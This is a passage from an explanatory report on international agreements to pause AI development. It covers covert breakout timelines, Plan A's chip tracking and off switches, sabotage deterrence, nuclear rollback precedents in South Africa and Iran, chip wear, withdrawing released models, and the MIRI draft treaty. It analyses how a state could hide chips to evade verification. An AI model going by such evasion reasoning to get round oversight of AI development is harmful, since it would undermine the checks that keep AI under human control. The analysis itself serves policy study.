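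Another assumption has the opposite effect. The model treats the moment when the follower passes the leader's frozen model as decisive. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, the leader would still be the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The breakout fails if only that final goal matters, but a two-year lead is plenty of time for a country that can use it to do lasting damage.

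The direction of the result is more robust than the date. In every case Gan tried that had a window, the window was shorter after 24 months than at the start. The shrinking depends on the cheat continuing to gain chips, which an agreement could change.

### Plan A

Gan had in mind the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They let AI improve under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause development until 2040.

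Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, lists the main rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspection, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about their work and prove that they run the code they claim to. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either government halt them.

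Companies would also have to publish their training methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this would speed up safety research and expose dangerous work. He wants other companies and countries to catch up with the frontier, so that nobody holds a monopoly.

According to the same interview, about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest, gives the tracked share as 98.5 percent. The project's own range for the untracked share goes as low as 0.1 percent. At the end of 2025, 1 percent of the world's chips was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish one of that year's largest training runs in under two and a half months.

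A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Plan A also aims to make the two countries more alike, and the window is shortest when they are similar. Publishing the leader's methods would shorten it further, since the follower would absorb them faster. If *d* doubled in the formula and nothing else changed, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8.

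But Gan assumes the follower can cheat with its entire research programme, which Plan A is designed to prevent. Under his square-root rule, a country that hid 1 percent of its chips could do research at a tenth of its normal speed, and his formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and the catch-up time would shrink only as fast as research methods improved. The country could instead seize its declared data centres and use everything it has, which would be much faster, but the other side would know at once. So whether Plan A gives enough warning depends mostly on whether chip tracking works.

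80,000 Hours summarises Kokotajlo's view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is a good argument while the open projects are advancing, but they stop advancing during the five-year pause, so a covert project that keeps going can pass them.

Kokotajlo also sees a problem with accumulating chips: if the deal broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built after the deal if either side abandons it. Each country could hold a remote off switch for the other's new chips, or the data centres could be built in third countries, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the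 cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the price of monitoring would hardly limit the agreement, and the question would be how often inspectors detect violations.

The plan's critics mostly doubt that it is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the two sides would still have to trust each other's declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and that the project's own assessment describes much of the core verification work as not started or not on track. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's chips, so the two presidents would bargain and threaten as they could without a treaty. It also argues that China, a rising power with a lead in many industries, is unlikely to accept such an invasive deal to make up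 for an eight-month lag. Kokotajlo replied that a deal with little structure is still better than none, and that the country behind usually has more reason to want one. His team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

Other critics fear surveillance, because nearly all AI use would run on monitored machines. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules with the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies more than ordinary people. The comparison works well for the chips but less well for the data that passes through them, because a pharmacy's records reveal far less than a person's conversations with an AI.

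Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that if somebody discovered a much more efficient way to train models, a few hidden chips might be enough for a breakout, and with full transparency everybody would learn the method. A reply pointed out that Plan A also tries to slow progress in methods. In the formula, such a discovery would raise *a* for every cheat at once, whatever the number of chips.

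### What a government could do with the warning

The mildest response to a breakout is to restart one's own programme. This works as a threat only if the other side believes it. In Gan's main example the threat is believable, because a government scores 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting while the other side cheats. Carrying it out would still start the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A government that thought the race dangerous enough would rather let the cheating side win, so its threat would not be believable.

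Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if the two sides race from the start, and 2.3 percent if both pause for 36 months. That difference strengthens the case for a pause, but it also means the leader would not restart in the first 6.1 months, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout during that time. After that, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough for the threat of restarting to work, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

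Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states already have reason to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI, and that the threat of sabotage deters such bids much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, a rival's project threatens other states whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it against them.

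A short window would be better used for sabotage than for restarting training. A saboteur only has to interrupt the other side's work, which it can do without being ahead or training anything itself, and it can prepare the attack years in advance. A successful attack also lengthens the window, because the cheat loses chips or time.

Longterm Wiki reports that critics at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ask whether governments could observe a rival's project well enough, where the red lines would be and whether an attack would escalate. A secret breakout would most likely happen at a hidden site, which a saboteur would have to find first. Bombing a declared data centre in a country with nuclear weapons is a very dangerous way to enforce a treaty. If the rival has copied its model weights elsewhere, the attack also destroys much less than it appears to.

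Red lines are harder to draw in AI than in nuclear strategy. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a hypothetical in which the only sign of a launch is that a panel of experts, known for disagreeing among themselves, thinks one has probably happened. Warning of an AI breakout would be more like this, so a government might wait too long for certainty or attack over a harmless training run.

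Plan A's off switches avoid some of the escalation, since nobody has to fire a missile. But a country whose economy relied less on AI chips could gain by shutting down everyone's, using an alleged violation as the pretext. The switches also reach only declared chips. They could punish a country with a hidden programme by shutting down its other data centres, but the secret work could go on.

### When inspection reveals too much

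Every method so far assumes that countries will let inspectors in. As Gan summarises them, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough to be sure that a rival isn't cheating may also learn where it is vulnerable or how its best technology works. The two sides won't agree if every arrangement reveals either too little to reassure one or too much for the other to accept, even if both would prefer fewer weapons.

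An inspector from the follower's side who examines a training run may see methods that the leader has kept secret. Gan's model leaves this problem out because its monitoring cost covers only resources. The leader would be hurt most, because the follower would absorb its ideas faster and the leader's window would shrink. More inspection would make an alarm more likely but leave less time to act on it. The leader might reasonably refuse inspections even if they cost nothing.

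A list of data centres' locations and security arrangements would also help an attacker choose targets. Friedman notes that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence, but an agreement backed by threats of sabotage gives both sides a reason to use them that way.

Plan A requires every company to publish its methods, which leaves inspectors none to steal and mostly removes the conflict between openness and security. But the leader has to give up its advantage in ideas before it knows whether the deal will last, and it can't take the methods back if the deal fails. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would show what kind of program a data centre ran without revealing the program or its data. So far these proofs take vastly more computation than the work they check, though inspectors might need them for only a tiny random sample of it.

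## Can latent AI capability be rolled back?

A pause like the one in Gan's model leaves both countries with the chips, staff and weights they already have. An agreement that also reduced those assets would leave more time to respond. Nuclear analysts call such a reduction rollback, and South Africa and Iran show how much of a programme it can remove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan of this kind for AI. It comes from MIRI, an institute that wants an international halt.

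### South Africa and Iran

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and voluntarily given them up, according to SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990, and engineers secretly took apart six finished bombs and a partly built seventh. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but its first declaration to the IAEA did not mention the weapons, as the Belfer Center notes, and de Klerk admitted to them only in March 1993. By then officials had destroyed the programme's records. Inspectors worked through thousands of pages of other documents before confirming in August 1994 that the bombs were gone, according to South African History Online.

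South Africa kept the uranium. In 2004 the Carnegie Endowment put the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 percent. Some has since been used to make medical isotopes, and IOL's *Terrorists could steal SA nuclear fuel* gives a later figure of roughly 220 kilograms. That would be enough for four gun-type bombs, the kind South Africa had built, if each needs the 50 kilograms Holdren estimates. The material sits in a vault at the Pelindaba research centre, under round-the-clock IAEA surveillance according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). Raiders breached the centre's fences in November 2007. Washington has repeatedly asked for the uranium, but President Jacob Zuma told Barack Obama that South Africa needed it and could guard it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands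 that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*.

The skills remained too, and some were offered for sale. In 2004 South African police found parts of a uranium enrichment plant at a factory south of Johannesburg, packed for shipment to Libya. Two engineers later pleaded guilty. One of them ran a company that had reportedly sold equipment to South Africa's own enrichment programme.

Iran had no bombs to dismantle, so it gave up material instead. Under the 2015 deal it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. It also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Inspectors put the surplus machines in storage under seal rather than destroying them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, three and a half years after they took effect.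 By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. At 39 kilograms per bomb, the amount in the earlier table, that would be enough for eleven bombs.

Israel and the United States then tried to roll the programme back by force. Their strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). A second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower grades (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Inspectors, who used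 to visit Iranian sites almost daily, saw only the Bushehr power plant in the three months before the report.

Each side blames the other for this gap. Iran's ambassador in Vienna attributes it to the attacks (Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). France, Germany, Britain and the United States say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out (Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026)). Iran's nuclear chief says the country built underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

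The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, because Iran lost most of its known centrifuges, but nobody can now say by how much. Goldston's calculation that a single cascade could enrich enough of the 60 percent stock for a bomb every 25 days still applies if Iran can reach the stock and has a cascade left. The 2015 deal did less permanent damage to Iran's program, but while it held, outsiders knew what remained.

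### Rented computing and chips

Rented computing is the easiest AI asset to take away, but a tenant keeps anything it has already copied from the host's machines. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Cutting off a tenant therefore lowers its latent capability for long only if other hosts also refuse to serve it.

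Chips are physical objects, so a government can gather them in a few places, switch them off or destroy them. Gathering them makes them easier to watch and gives rivals fewer targets to disable if the owner cheats, but the owner could still seize them and start training. Switching chips off is also reversible. Iran put centrifuges it had stored under seal back into use, and an owner could probably restart an idle cluster in days.

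Destroying AI chips would roll back capability for much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also closed the chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

They decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips, and because the world would lose the use of existing AI. It would also be very expensive. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $600 billion.

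A remote off switch would be cheaper, but nobody has one that could withstand a determined state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could survive covert attacks by a capable government. They hope technicians could then refit older chips within another one or two years.

### How fast chips wear out

A stock of chips also shrinks without any agreement, though more slowly than people often assume. Meta published one of the few large measurements of chip failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced 220 of them to faulty chips or chip memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year. The real loss was probably smaller, since technicians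 can often reset or repair a chip.

Other evidence on service lives is consistent with this. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia chips, ran for nearly seven years, although it needed three rounds of large-scale repairs. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts. A Google executive said in 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old versions of the company's own AI chips were still fully in use.

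Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, and much less often because the old ones fail. An agreement that stopped the supply of better chips would remove the main reason to retire them. Only breakdowns would then shrink the stock, and if 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, just over half would still work after seven years.

The table shows the position over time of an owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents who gets no new chips. It assumes that the owner loses 9 percent of its chips each year and that the world's stock, 20.2 million at the start, triples each year, which is near its recent pace. The last two columns give the time to train a model that needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with today's methods.

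| Years | Chips still working | Share of the world's stock | Training time, methods improve threefold a year | Training time, methods stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 145 days | 145 days |
| 1 | 91,000 | 1 in 670 | 53 days | 159 days |
| 2 | 83,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 19 days | 175 days |
| 3 | 75,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 7 days | 192 days |
| 5 | 62,000 | 1 in 79,000 | 1 day | 232 days |

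The owner stops being competitive within two or three years, but any fixed capability becomes easier to reach every year, provided the owner learns the new methods. Ageing works as rollback only in the last column, and it works slowly there.

### Staff and published methods

A government cannot erase what its engineers know. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they paid many of these scientists to do civilian research at home. The best-known programme, the International Science and Technology Center, opened in Moscow in 1994, and Russia left it in 2015.

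Evaluations of these programmes found mixed results. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured what scientists said they would do, not what they did, and those who won grants may have had better prospects at home even without them.

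The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more critical in 2007. It examined 97 projects in a similar Department of Energy programme, involving about 6,450 scientists, and found that more than half of the scientists claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The programme was meant to stop old weapons skills from spreading, but it was also helping the institutes that held those skills to survive. Paying experts to stay where they are can therefore prevent their expertise from dying out.

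Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a precedent for AI. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Paying all 5,000 a deliberately generous $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, so money would hardly be the obstacle. But these researchers could do harm without moving to a hostile state, because their current employers already do the work that the agreement would ban.

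Waiting for skills to fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought could happen with nuclear weapon design, looks less promising for AI. Many of the methods and much of the code are already public, and anyone who keeps a capable open-weight model can use it to explain them, so part of the staff's skill would be preserved in the model.

### Withdrawing a released model

Developers have sometimes tried to withdraw a published model. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released an open-weight language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights and soon put them back online.

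The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that its training data included images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards wherever feasible. Runway, which had published the model, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Identical copies stayed available under other accounts, and the main visible effect was that programs fetching the file from the old address stopped working.

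Withdrawal can still reduce use, especially for the largest models. Few people own the eight to 32 chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most of its users depend on a hosting company. Governments could order those companies to stop offering it, but that would not affect a state or a criminal group with its own machines.

Such a model can remain harmful as it ages. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was outdated when Thiel wrote, and its successor had been trained on data with most explicit images filtered out, but the old version was still the most popular choice for making explicit pictures. Age reduces the danger from models that help with cyberattacks, at least against machines whose owners install security updates, more than the danger from models that help with a pathogen, although vaccines and better detection could eventually reduce the pathogen danger too.

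An old model can also improve. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to keep testing existing models because somebody may discover a new way of prompting them that makes them much more capable without further training.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, so chips could not be hidden by reporting them as broken.

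Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The governing council could also cap yearly production so that members could replace worn-out chips but not stockpile them for a later breakout.

The limits on training, with the time each would take on 16 H100s at the drafters' assumed speed, are these:

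| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free | about a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | up to 2 years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned | more than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned | more than 10 weeks |

The last row shows how the draft deals with released weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. They concede that nobody can stop people from using the ones whose weights are public, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

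That cap would have forbidden training R1 from V3, which took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. It would also have forbidden Moonshot's extension of Kimi K2, which took more than ten times as much compute. But turning LLaMA into Alpaca took only about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of what anyone could use without permission. The cap could therefore keep an old model from becoming much more capable, but it could not stop the model's holder from specialising it or removing its safeguards.

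The drafters name other things the agreement could not undo or guarantee. A government could sabotage its own search for chips and keep some back. A few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed. If a model already existed that could do great harm just by being run, inspectors would have to control inference as well as training, which would be far more invasive.

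That last condition has become more pressing since August 2025, when they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that today's models already do, at least for a team of experts.

Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority. The MIRI draft relies more on the two powers' own intelligence services, and on a right to sabotage or bomb a project as a last resort.

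Before leaving the treaty, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues know of no existing treaty that requires as much, and they acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. A government that leaves because it wants advanced AI would have little reason to give up its chips.

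### Are chip limits enough?

The most disputed part of the draft is its limits on research. It would ban or control work on better training methods for general AI, training spread across multiple sites, and faster chips or better ways to make them. Larger permitted training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

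Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think chip limits would soon fail without them. They assume the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one H100 could do what takes 16 today after two and a half years. A high-end gaming card from 2022, with about a third of an H100's rated speed, could do it after three and a half. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which the team considers impractical and wrong.

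Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar jump could make an agreement unsafe with little warning. Entirely different approaches to AI might need few chips from the start.

However, chip limits may themselves slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need chips for experiments. Peter Barnett, one of the drafters, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by estimating the computation behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have happened even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. That supports the case for restricting research, but a strict cap might have prevented the other half.

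*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the threefold rate at small scale. An earlier estimate was that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold, even after including other published results. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. A hundredfold over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would take more than six years before a single H100 could do what 16 do today, and about nine before the gaming card could.

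The two findings are consistent, since an idea discovered on a few chips may deliver its full benefit only on thousands. Small hidden clusters would then become dangerous more slowly than the drafters fear. Research limits would matter more against a government that openly seized its declared data centres, because it could apply several years of new ideas at full scale at once.

Some of the faster estimates of progress would also fall under an agreement, because the gains from distillation would run out once nobody trained stronger models.

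Critics can also object that research limits are hard to define and enforce. A better training method helps both drug-discovery models and general ones. Training chatbots on human feedback began partly as safety research and then made them much more useful. The drafters cite as a precedent American controls on cryptography, which the government treated as a munition until 1996, but strong encryption still spread across the internet in the 1990s. They also cite the American rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb.

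Enforcement would depend on people rather than machines. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside some organisations, and asylum for informants. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, perhaps ten people or fewer would end up controlling superintelligence. They also expect that cutting off funding and publication would prevent much of the research, because most researchers want to keep a legal job. These measures would probably slow open research a great deal, but they would have less effect on a government's secret laboratory, where researchers would have legal jobs and no need to publish.
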